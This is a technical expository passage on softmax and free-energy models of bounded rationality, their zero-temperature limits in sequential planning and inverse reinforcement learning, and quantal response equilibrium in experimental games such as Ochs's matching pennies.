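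Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the free-energy rule on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the subject had to set three circles to black or white so that every patch matched in at least one position. One of the eight possible answers was correct. Subjects first practised four puzzles with 10 seconds for each attempt. After that, they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which. A fifth puzzle also appeared among the four they had practised.

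For each subject, Ortega and Stocker fitted one set of utilities per puzzle and one β per time limit. The fitted β rose with the time available, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. The divergence between observed and predicted choices averaged 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a softmax rule with no default. With little time, people fell back on answers that were often right for other puzzles, and on all-black or all-white answers.

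This is evidence for the rule, since nothing in the fitting procedure forced β to rise with time. By my count the model uses 44 adjustable numbers per subject to describe 105 independent choice frequencies, so it could have failed to fit them. However, Ortega and Stocker calculated p0 by averaging the same test choices they used to judge the fit, rather than measuring it independently. The softmax rule also has seven fewer adjustable numbers, so it would probably have fitted somewhat worse in any case. They had to fix the scale of β by convention, so the experiment shows how β changed with time but not how large it was.

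The fifth puzzle makes it hard to read the fitted utilities as preferences. It was the most common practice puzzle with the colours reversed, but subjects did not learn its solution, and their fitted utilities for it were comparatively flat. Most likely, they wanted to solve it as much as the others but could not see how. Read as preferences, the flat utilities would instead mean that they hardly cared which answer they gave. The fitted utilities therefore combine what people want with what they have learned to recognize, and raising β without limit would not supply the missing knowledge.

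Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, avoided this problem by setting the utilities themselves. Ten subjects moved a handle to one of four overlapping targets, scoring 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. When the targets were equally likely, a tighter time limit cut the average reaction time from 202 to 154 milliseconds. Subjects then hit the target less often, and their movements carried less information about which target had appeared, 1.42 bits instead of 1.56. When one target was more likely than the others, subjects used only 1.0 to 1.1 bits and hit about as often as before. The theory predicts this saving, because less deliberation is needed when the default already favours the common target.

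Schach and colleagues acknowledge that most other models of decision-making also predict worse performance under time pressure. The effect is not entirely consistent. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* reports an experiment on identifying stimuli in which tighter time limits reduced the information in people's responses, but expected utility fell significantly only when the stimuli became harder to perceive.

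Measuring p0 directly is harder than limiting time. An experimenter could give people almost no time and record what they do, but Schach and colleagues warn that people may then not respond at all. In their main analysis, they instead assumed that subjects had fully adapted their defaults to the targets. They also estimated β separately for the equal and unequal targets and found no significant difference. With ten subjects, this is weak evidence that a β measured on one task applies to another, even one that differs only in how often each target appears.

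## Plans with chance events and many steps

In the umbrella example, we averaged over the weather before applying the softmax rule, so the rule didn't have to account for chance. Many decisions don't allow this shortcut because choices and chance events alternate. A driver picks a road, may meet a traffic jam, and then picks again. A model of such a plan needs a way to value events the agent doesn't control, and raising β leads to perfect choice only if the model values those events correctly.

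Suppose an agent can take a safe payment worth 5, or a gamble worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 1, so a maximizer always takes the safe payment.

### A separate β for every node

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, represent a plan as a tree. At some nodes the agent picks the next branch, and at others chance or an opponent does. Each node h has its own inverse temperature β(h) and its own default distribution p0(x|h) over the branches x. At a chance node, the default distribution gives the real probabilities of the events. Each branch also has a reward R(x|h). To find the value V of every node, we start at the ends of the tree, where V is zero, and work backwards with

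V(h) = (1/β(h)) log Σ p0(x|h) exp(β(h) × [R(x|h) + V(hx)]),

where hx is the node that branch x leads to. This is the free-energy value (1/β) log Z from the previous section, with the value of the rest of the plan added to each branch's reward.

As β(h) goes to infinity, V(h) approaches the value of the best branch. As it goes to zero, V(h) approaches the average over the branches, and as it goes to minus infinity, V(h) approaches the value of the worst branch. The gamble's value therefore depends on the β of its chance node:

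| β at the chance node | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 |
| −1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.44 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.70 |
| ∞ | 10 |

For β near zero, the value is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance of the payoffs. Risk therefore raises the value when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative. The agent values the gamble more than the safe payment whenever β is above 0.44.

Expected-utility maximization requires β to go to infinity at the agent's nodes and to zero at the chance nodes. The recursion then becomes the Bellman equation, in which a state's value is the best available sum of immediate reward and expected future value. If β instead goes to minus infinity at the other nodes, the agent plans for the worst case, which suits a game like chess. Backgammon needs all three settings, for the player's moves, the opponent's moves and the dice. Ortega and colleagues add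 that planning for the best outcome is correct when the environment shares the agent's goals.

The modeller has to specify which nodes are chance nodes, because the recursion cannot determine this. Ortega and Braun note that applying the free-energy rule directly to whole histories gives every node the same β. To vary β from node to node, they adjust the rewards so that behaviour stays the same, as in the equivalent decision problems of the previous section. But this adjustment grows without bound as a node's β approaches zero, unless the node already follows its default distribution. The Bellman equation comes from setting β to zero directly at the chance nodes. Raising a single β shared by all nodes moves β at the chance nodes away from zero.

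Ortega and Braun also interpret β as the number of options that an agent samples at a node before keeping the best one. They prove that the choice probabilities under sampling and under the free-energy rule become exponentially close as β grows. This only weakly supports the interpretation, because both procedures approach always picking the best option as β grows, so their probabilities must converge. In the earlier example with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the free-energy rule with a uniform default picks the best option 73% of the time at β = 1, while an agent that draws one option at random picks it 33% of the time. At β = 5 the figures are 99.3% and 87%. Doubling the utilities would change the free-energy figures but not the sampling ones.

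### Weighting whole trajectories

A widely used model in inverse reinforcement learning shows what happens when chance events share the agent's β. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assign probabilities to trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). They omit β, which is equivalent to absorbing it into the reward. This is a softmax choice among complete plans, so the agent picks the best plan as β → ∞.

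Even without chance events, softmax can be extended to many steps in more than one way. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model, which applies softmax to whole trajectories, with a rule that applies it at each junction, using the value of continuing optimally from there. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which start on the same road. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction rule gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. If one route were better than the others, both models would give it probability one in the zero-temperature limit.

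For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward) × probability of the chance events.

At β = 1, the safe payment has a weight of exp(5) ≈ 148. Winning the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × exp(10) ≈ 2,203, and losing it has a weight of 0.9. The agent therefore gambles about 94% of the time, although the gamble is worth 4 less on average than the safe payment. In the zero-temperature limit, it always gambles.

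More generally, as β goes to infinity, this agent takes whichever action could lead to the highest total reward, however small the chance. If the gamble paid off only once in a million times, the agent would still prefer it at any β above about 2.8.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced the formula as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Their study of taxi routes treated the road network as deterministic, so the problem did not arise. The distribution they were approximating has a different fault, which is that the agent acts as if it could see the results of chance events before choosing. The distribution fixes in advance how each chance event would turn out, applies softmax to the trajectories that remain possible, and averages over the possible outcomes. In the example, the agent gambles 99.3% of the time when the gamble would win and 0.7% when it would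 lose, or 10.5% overall. In the limit it gambles only when it would win, which is exactly 10% of the time.

The approximation also assumes that the sum of the trajectories' weights is the same however the chance events turn out. In this example, the sum is 148 times larger when the gamble would win.

### Planning as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, finds the same optimism in control as inference, which treats planning as statistical inference. This approach adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of the plan, which is "yes" with probability exp(β × reward). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, we first subtract a constant so that no reward is above zero. The planner then assumes that every variable is "yes" and infers which actions the agent probably took.

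Subtracting 10 from each payoff in the example gives −5 for the safe payment and 0 or −10 for the gamble. At β = 1, the safe payment produces a "yes" with probability exp(−5), or 0.7%, and the gamble produces one with probability just over 10%. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, then given a "yes", the probability that the agent gambled is 94%. This inference is correct, but it identifies the action that most likely preceded a very good outcome, whereas a maximizer wants the action with the highest average payoff.

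According to Levine, the optimism arises because assuming success changes the probabilities of the chance events as well as the actions. In the example, assuming a "yes" raises the probability that the gamble wins from 10% to 99.96%. The agent plans as if it had some control over its luck, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can have disastrous outcomes.

Levine also states that as the temperature goes to zero, the solution approaches the standard optimal control solution. This is true when the environment is deterministic or the planner keeps the probabilities of chance events fixed, but not for the uncorrected inference, under which the planner always takes the gamble.

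### Maximum causal entropy

The fix is to let the model adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions but not those of chance events. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that the agent does not know future states when it acts, so those states cannot influence its earlier actions. Their method therefore uses causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given only what has already happened. It selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the demonstrator's average behaviour on chosen features.

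For a known reward, the resulting policy maximizes expected total reward plus 1/β times the causal entropy. We can compute it backwards from the last step:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

P(a|s) = exp(β × [Q(s,a) − V(s)]).

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and the sum in the first line runs over the possible next states s′. This sum is an ordinary average over chance events, and the exponential in the second line applies only to actions. Apart from constants due to the uniform default, the two lines are the tree recursion with β at the agent's nodes and zero at the chance nodes. Levine derives the same equations by fixing the probabilities of the chance events.

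The probability of taking the gamble under the two models is:

| β | Weighting trajectories | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 37.5% | 29% |
| 0.44 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 94% | 1.8% |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% |

No positive β makes the trajectory model predict fewer gambles than 37.5%.

In general, the repaired model's expected reward approaches the optimum as β grows. By the previous section's bound, an agent with a uniform default over n actions loses at most log(n)/β on a single choice. By the same argument, the causal entropy policy loses at most T log(n)/β in expected reward over T steps with at most n actions at each. Ziebart and colleagues also note that the algorithm becomes the standard method for solving the Bellman equation when a true maximum replaces the soft one.

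The choice of model strongly affects inferred rewards. Suppose a demonstrator follows the causal entropy policy at β = 1 and gambles 1.8% of the time. An analyst who knows β and the values of the safe payment and of losing, but uses the trajectory model, will infer that the prize is worth 2.9 to the demonstrator when its true value is 10.

Ziebart and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the limit, to use their model at a finite β. If the environment's probabilities and the average features are known, the model minimizes the worst-case log loss in predicting the demonstrator's actions. This is a good reason for a cautious forecaster to use the model, but not a reason to think that a demonstrator actually maximizes reward plus entropy.

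One test used five simulated helicopter flights of 100 steps each, made by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. An earlier method learned poorly from these flights because no cost function made the noisy behaviour optimal. A controller optimized for the costs learned with causal entropy performed at least as well as the demonstrations. The errors were random by design, so this result is evidence that the causal entropy method copes with noise, but the test did not cover systematic mistakes.

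In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) developed the approach further and applied it to pedestrians and multi-player games. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

### A limit that depends on planning depth

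Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent has a preferred distribution over future states and picks actions that it expects to bring the future close to that distribution. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when such an agent behaves like a reward maximizer. They make each future's preferred probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward) and measure closeness by the KL divergence. When the agent can observe the state, this amounts to scoring each sequence of actions by

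expected total reward + (1/β) × entropy of the future states.

The entropy measures how unpredictable the future states are. In a one-step problem, the agent always picks the action with the highest score, so β controls how much it values unpredictable outcomes relative to reward, not how often it makes random errors. The gamble's expected reward is 4 lower than the safe payment's, and its unpredictability adds 0.33/β to its score, so the agent gambles only if β is below about 0.08. If two actions have the same expected reward, the agent prefers the less predictable one, even in the zero-temperature limit. It would choose a coin flip between 10 and 0 over a certain 5, while a maximizer would be indifferent.

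Da Costa and colleagues prove that the agent maximizes reward in the zero-temperature limit if there are finitely many states, actions and steps, and the agent knows the rewards and the probability of each action's results. If it cannot observe the state directly, it must also infer the state exactly.

Even under these conditions, the standard form of active inference guarantees Bellman-optimal behaviour only when the agent plans a single step ahead. It scores sequences of actions fixed in advance, adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with each action, and picks the action with the highest total. A maximizer instead accounts for being able to respond later to what it finds.

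Suppose a driver can take a slow road worth 6, or a fast road to a junction where a sign shows which of two bridges is open. Each bridge is open half the time. Crossing is worth 10, and reaching a closed bridge is worth 0. The best plan is to take the fast road and follow the sign, which is worth 10. But if the driver must choose a bridge before seeing the sign, the fast road is worth only 5 on average. As β goes to infinity, the standard agent therefore takes the slow road. If each road is followed by a choice between two actions, the agent takes the fast road only when β is below 0.69, because it values the unpredictability of the sign, so lowering the temperature enough makes it switch to the worse road.

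A recursive version called sophisticated inference solves this problem by working backwards and assuming that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the zero-temperature limit, this version is optimal for any finite number of steps. They caution that the published algorithm usually approximates the inference to save computation, so the reward it earns in practice depends on the approximation's accuracy. They also treat what people optimize as an empirical question, and cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open as well as pursue reward.

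### Long plans need lower temperatures

In the limits for maximum causal entropy and sophisticated inference, β grows while the number of steps stays fixed. In practice, the modeller may fix β and apply the model to longer tasks, which tends to move its behaviour away from the limit.

Suppose that each step offers ten actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the others, and that a mistake has no effect on later steps. At β = 5, the agent picks the right action with probability 1/(1 + 9 × exp(−5)), or about 94%. It gets 100 steps in a row right only 0.3% of the time. Raising β brings the chance of a flawless run arbitrarily close to 100% for any fixed number of steps, but at any fixed β that chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

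To complete 100 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, the agent needs a β of about 11.4, and for 10,000 steps it needs about 16. Each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to β because the value of the best action always exceeds that of the next best by 1. If this gap can be arbitrarily small, β has to grow in proportion to the number of steps to guarantee that the total expected loss stays below a given amount.

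Over 100 steps, the agent at β = 5 makes 5.7 mistakes on average and earns about 94% of the available reward. If instead any mistake ends the task and each correct step earns 1, the causal entropy policy at β = 5 completes all 100 steps about 94% of the time. With an early mistake, the agent would lose all the reward it could still earn, so it almost never makes one. Nearly all of the risk comes at the last step, where a mistake loses only 1.

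This carefulness depends on the assumption that the agent correctly calculates what each action leads to, even though its choice of action is random. A person who overlooks a consequence 60 steps ahead could easily make the fatal mistake early on, but at β = 5 the model gives that mistake almost no probability.

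## Games: quantal response equilibrium and the Nash limit

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so softmax players have to allow for one another's errors. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player does so correctly.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In 1995 the economist Jack Ochs reported an experiment on a lopsided version of matching pennies. Player 1 chooses up or down while player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 wins 4 if the choices are up and left, and 1 if they are down and right. Player 2 wins 1 in the other two cases. The loser gets nothing.

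Player 2 is indifferent between left and right only if player 1 chooses up half the time. Player 1 is indifferent only if the probability p of left satisfies 4p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.2. At any other pair of probabilities, at least one player would gain by switching, so the only Nash equilibrium has player 1 choosing up 50% of the time and player 2 choosing left 20% of the time. The size of the prize of 4 affects only player 2's equilibrium behaviour, even though only player 1 can win it. If the prize were 400, player 1 would still choose up half the time.

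In a logit QRE, both players follow the softmax rule:

P(up) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × [U(up) − U(down)]))

P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × [U(left) − U(right)])).

Player 1's expected utilities depend on P(left) and player 2's depend on P(up), so the two equations must both hold at once. A solution is called a fixed point because when each player responds to the other's probabilities, the same probabilities result. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists.

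Ochs paid the two players at different rates, so McKelvey and Palfrey converted the prizes into 1982 US cents. Player 1's prizes became 1.114 and 0.2785, and player 2's became 1.114. In these units, the players are in equilibrium at β = 1.85 if player 1 chooses up 61.6% of the time and player 2 chooses left 38.3% of the time. Up is then worth 0.427 to player 1 and down is worth 0.172, and for that difference the softmax rule gives up a probability of 61.6%. The same calculation for player 2 returns 38.3%. Other values of β give these equilibria:

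| β | Player 1 chooses up | Player 2 chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 53.0% | 20.4% |
| ∞ | 50% | 20% |

Because of the large prize, Player 1 chooses up more than half the time at every finite β above zero. Player 2 responds by choosing left less often, but not by enough to offset the prize's effect. Economists call this the own-payoff effect. It disappears at both ends of the table, so the limit alone would not show it.

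### Which Nash equilibria the limit reaches

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit QREs converges as β grows without bound, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, at the limit, one of a player's actions is worth Δ less than another. Expected utilities vary continuously with the other players' probabilities, so for every large enough β the gap is at least Δ/2. The odds of the worse action against the better one are then at most exp(−βΔ/2), which goes to zero, so the worse action has probability zero in the limit.

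Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any such sequence. Suppose that two people each win 1 if both press a button, and nothing otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to press, because pressing alone wins nothing. But in a QRE the other person always presses with some probability, so pressing has the higher expected payoff. Each person presses 66% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5, and this probability approaches 1 as β grows.

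Other games have several Nash equilibria that QREs do approach. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 7, and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 10 to each hunter, but only if both hunt it. The Nash equilibria are for both to hunt stag, for both to hunt hare, and for each to hunt stag with probability 0.7. McKelvey and Palfrey choose among the equilibria by starting at β = 0, where everyone picks at random, and following the QRE continuously as β rises. In almost every game, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

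At β = 0, each hunter hunts stag half the time, so hunting stag is worth 5 and hunting hare is worth 7. As β rises, the hunters shift towards hare, which makes stag worth still less. They hunt stag 43% of the time at β = 0.1 and 3.5% at β = 0.5. In the limit they always hunt hare, although both would do better if they both hunted stag. Above a β of about 1.1, the game has two further QREs, which approach the stag equilibrium and the mixed one as β grows, but neither is connected to the path that starts at β = 0.

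Nash equilibrium allows either outcome, but the path predicts hare, and an experiment could test that prediction. Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) relates the path to older theories of equilibrium selection, including risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to someone who picks each action half the time.

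However, the prediction depends heavily on where the path starts. Suppose the analyst lists three ways of hunting stag as separate actions, even though all three have the same payoffs for everyone. At β = 0, each hunter goes for stag three quarters of the time, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 7.5, and the path leads to the stag equilibrium. This is the same problem as with the ten buses, except that here it does not fade as β grows. A default distribution that favours stag strongly enough would have the same effect.

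The shape of the noise matters less in some games. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) studied two-player games with two actions per player and two pure equilibria, like the hunters' game. They found that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the path from random play reaches the same Nash equilibrium for a wide class of noise models that treat players and actions symmetrically. This is evidence that the selection is not an accident of the logit formula, but all these models start with every action equally likely.

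### Finite β is not a blurred limit

In a game, one player's errors change what is best for the others, so small errors at a finite β can move play far from the Nash equilibrium.

*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal response* shows that even a game with one Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria at finite β, using the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. There, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose defecting gains a player 1 if the other cooperates but only 0.01 if the other defects. At β = 10, both players cooperate 16% of the time in one logit equilibrium. In two others, one player cooperates about 45% of the time and the other about 1%. The first player loses almost nothing by cooperating with a near-certain defector, so they cooperate often, which gives the other player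 a strong reason to keep defecting. As β → ∞, the probability that each player defects tends to 1.

In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games with several moves. They applied the softmax rule at each move, as if a different agent made each one. Every agent anticipates the errors of those who move later. The logit form again selects one equilibrium in almost every game. Here it is a sequential equilibrium, which also requires sensible play at points the players never expect to reach. The predictions depend on how the analyst divides a plan into choices, as with the driver's routes in the previous section. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that these predictions match some experimental findings by Schotter and colleagues (1994) on games that differ only in inessential details of their layout.

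The centipede game shows why errors at later moves matter. Goeree and colleagues describe a version in which A can end the game at once by taking $4 and leaving $1 for B. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave $2 for A. The players keep alternating, and the sums grow with each pass. The player with the last move should take. Knowing this, the other player should take one move earlier, and by the same reasoning A should take at the start. In laboratory experiments, fewer than 10% of players in A's position take at the start.

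Now suppose that A could take $16 at the third move. A perfect maximizer should then pass at the start if B passes more than one time in seven. As β grows, B passes by mistake too rarely to make this worthwhile, and the model returns to the classical prediction.

QRE can be far from Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for whoever made it and minus a penalty for the other. The Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum, because each gains by slightly undercutting any higher claim. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) reports that for some bonuses and penalties, the logit equilibrium puts almost all claims near the maximum.

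QRE is also hard to compute because everyone's probabilities must be consistent with each other. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) put the practical limit for fitting it at about 100 strategies in total. In a game with many moves, the number of complete strategies grows exponentially, and Hou (2026) developed a way to follow the path to the Nash limit without listing them all.

### What Ochs's players did

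Turocy refitted the data from Ochs's experiment, using the same four blocks as McKelvey and Palfrey. The last two columns of the table give his estimates of β by two methods.

| Periods | Observed: up, left | Fitted QRE: up, left | β from equilibrium | β from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
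| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | effectively infinite | 0 |

In the first block, Nash equilibrium predicts player 1 better than the fitted QRE does. The observed rate is 0.527, and Nash gives 0.500 while QRE gives 0.616. QRE does much better on player 2, where Nash gives 0.200 for an observed 0.366. Overall, the geometric mean of the probabilities Nash assigns to the observed pairs of choices is 24.1%, which is worse than the 25% from uniform random guessing. The fitted QRE reaches 25.5%. The best any fixed pair of frequencies could do is 26.0%, so QRE achieves a bit more than half of the small possible improvement over guessing.

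The model fits the third block well, with both fitted frequencies within half a percentage point of the data. We can check this by finding the β that exactly explains each player's choices. In the first block, it is 0.47 for player 1 and 9.1 for player 2, which is hard to reconcile with one level of precision for both. The values are 1.1 and 2.7 in the second block and 3.2 and 3.4 in the third, so the players came to behave closely to what the one-parameter model predicts.

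In the last block, which produced the infinite β, both players mostly chose the worse action. Player 1 chose up 45.5% of the time, so left was the better choice for player 2, who chose it only 28.5% of the time. Given that 28.5%, up was worth 1.14 to player 1 in Ochs's original units and down was worth 0.715. In every logit QRE of this game with a positive finite β, player 1 chooses up more than half the time. No QRE fits these data well, and the one that gives them the highest likelihood is at the Nash end of the path, so the infinite β is not evidence that the players learned to maximize perfectly.

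The second method, which the economists Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed in 2005, avoids solving for an equilibrium. It computes each action's expected payoff from the other player's observed frequencies, then fits the softmax rule to those payoffs. Both players did worse in the last block than they would have by choosing uniformly at random, so the fitted β is 0, which means uniform play. This corresponds to infinite temperature, whereas the first method gave zero temperature for the same data. The last block covers only four periods, so some of this could be chance.

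The two methods should agree if the model is right and there are enough data. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) proves that they return the same β whenever the observed frequencies form an exact logit QRE, so a large gap between them suggests that the model is wrong or the data are too few. With few data, both estimates can also be far from the true β. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each with a true β of 1.5, and both methods gave estimates ranging from 0 to more than 5. The average estimate was 1.35 for the method based on observed payoffs and 1.50 for the other.

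### A model that fits everything

QRE often fits laboratory data far better than Nash equilibrium does. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok point out that QRE must fit at least as well, because Nash equilibrium is the special case without noise and the analyst can choose the amount of noise. The limit theorem therefore guarantees part of the success that researchers report as support for QRE.

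In its general form, QRE adds random terms to expected payoffs, as McFadden's derivation of the softmax rule does, but requires only that each term averages zero. Haile and colleagues kept the terms independent but let their distributions differ between actions. Their main result is that QRE can then exactly match any behaviour in any finite simultaneous-move game, as long as every action has positive probability.

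Ochs's last block shows how the proof works for two actions. In the original units, left was worth 0.545 to player 2 and right was worth 0.455, but player 2 chose right 71.5% of the time. Suppose left has no noise and right has noise of +0.2 with probability 0.715 and −0.502 otherwise, which averages zero. Player 2 then picks right when the noise is positive, because right's total is 0.655, and picks left when the noise is negative, because right's total is below zero. Player 2 therefore chooses right exactly 71.5% of the time.

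For player 1, noise on down of +0.5 with probability 0.545 and −0.599 otherwise likewise reproduces the observed frequencies. Each player now responds to the other's observed frequencies with their own observed frequencies, so the observed play is a QRE. This construction works for any gap in payoffs and any frequency strictly between 0 and 1. This version is close to one in Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper. Haile and colleagues extend it to any number of actions and to continuous noise. They also prove that the result holds if the noise terms share one distribution but can depend on each other.

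Without further assumptions, QRE can describe two players who mostly choose the worse action as readily as two who mostly choose the better one. The result also covers a single person choosing alone, which matters for inferring rewards. Haile and colleagues argue that any prediction comes from what the analyst assumes about the noise, so those assumptions need separate support. They say that they are not criticizing the idea of QRE.

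### Putting the predictions back

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues reply that the critique is irrelevant in practice, because nearly every application assumes independent and identically distributed noise. The usual logit model, with one β for all players, is restrictive. In Ochs's game, its equilibria form a single curve in the square of possible frequencies, so the model rules out nearly every point in the square.

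How much the logit formula restricts the data depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted. One action is so bad that the model gives it nearly zero probability unless the noise is very large. That leaves one frequency to fit with one parameter, so the model can produce essentially any split between the other two actions, provided that the Nash action is at least as common as the other. A good fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for the logit formula.

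Goeree and colleagues had already given a more general answer in 2005, in response to an earlier draft of the critique. Their regular QRE drops the random terms and places four conditions directly on how choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff, with the other payoffs fixed, makes it more likely.
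- An action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

In Ochs's game, the last condition is quite demanding. Player 1 should choose up more than half the time whenever left has a probability above 0.2, and player 2 should choose left less than half the time whenever up has a probability above 0.5. Both can hold only if up has a probability of at least 0.5 and left has one between 0.2 and 0.5, a region that covers 15% of the square. The first three blocks fall inside this region and the fourth falls outside. This test requires no parameter estimates.

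The conditions also imply the own-payoff effect. For a similar game, Goeree and colleagues proved that raising player 1's large prize makes player 1 more likely to choose the action that can win it, while Nash equilibrium predicts no change. They cite several experiments that found the effect.

These predictions do not support the logit formula in particular. Goeree and colleagues showed that in their game, a logit model with a separate β for each player can reach every point inside the region that regular QRE allows. Letting β differ between the two players therefore removes most of what the formula adds to regular QRE.

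Ordinary-looking noise can also violate the requirement that better actions be more common. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the noise has a variance of 10 on the first option and 0.01 on the others. If the noise is normally distributed, a person picks the first option about a quarter of the time and almost never picks the second, although the second is worth more. Goeree and colleagues say they know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this. An experimenter could test the requirement, which makes it a better foundation than a choice of noise distribution that nobody can observe.

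### One β for many games

Haile and colleagues argue that the most promising tests hold the noise distribution fixed and compare behaviour across games. This gives much stronger predictions than estimating a new β for every game, which lets analysts hide a failure by adjusting β. The results they collect are mixed.

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999) used a single distribution to explain how claims changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts the same minimum claim in all of them. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) studied constant-sum centipede games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. They found that QRE fitted better than a learning model and accounted for players becoming more likely to take as a match went on.

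Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) formally tested and rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution predicted play poorly across the games they analysed. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) could not fit both players in asymmetric two-action games with a single β, so they proposed a separate β for each player. In another set of matching pennies games, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed noise and could fit the data only after adding risk aversion. Risk aversion may well belong in the model, since many people dislike risk, but it adds another parameter to adjust.

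One reason for these failures is probably the size of the stakes. If β per dollar stays fixed, mistakes should almost vanish when every prize becomes 100 times larger. Goeree and colleagues report that when Laury and Holt (2002) raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred, choices did not become less variable. A rule that raises payoffs to a power fitted those choices better, because it depends on the ratio of two payoffs instead of their difference. As we saw for single choices, that rule also becomes perfect maximization in its limit, so knowing the limit does not help predict which rule will still fit when payoffs change scale.

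Friedman and Mauersberger tested an intermediate model, symmetric QRE, on two sets of matching pennies experiments. It adds three conditions to those of regular QRE: all players respond to payoffs in the same way, only differences in payoffs matter, and the names of the actions don't matter. In their examples, the added conditions cut the range of allowed behaviour by more than half, but the model still performed nearly as well as regular QRE on the data. Where it failed, one player seemed noisier than the other, and they think the most likely reason is that some players faced a more complicated problem. No version of QRE with one fixed β accounts for how hard a problem is to think through.

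### Rivals

Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash", but other models can explain it too, including their own cognitive hierarchy model. In that model, some players choose at random, and the others choose the best action given their mistaken belief that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than they do.

In Ochs's game, a player 1 who believes the opponent chooses at random expects a payoff of 2 from up and 0.5 from down, and so chooses up. A player 2 who expects some opponents like this chooses right. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts, as QRE does, that player 1 chooses up more than half the time and player 2 chooses left less than half the time. In QRE, this happens because players make errors in choosing, even though they understand each other perfectly. In the cognitive hierarchy, it happens because players misunderstand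 each other, and they choose without errors given what they believe. The cognitive hierarchy is also a limiting case of a QRE model in which players differ in skill and misjudge one another's skill.

*The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2023) also studies the limit, but without requiring the logit formula. It calls a Nash equilibrium an empirical equilibrium if it is the limit of regular QREs as players become more sophisticated. Some empirical equilibria are not limits of behavior in any model that adds random terms to payoffs and makes better actions more likely. Which Nash equilibria are limits of imperfect play therefore depends on the kinds of imperfection the theorist allows.

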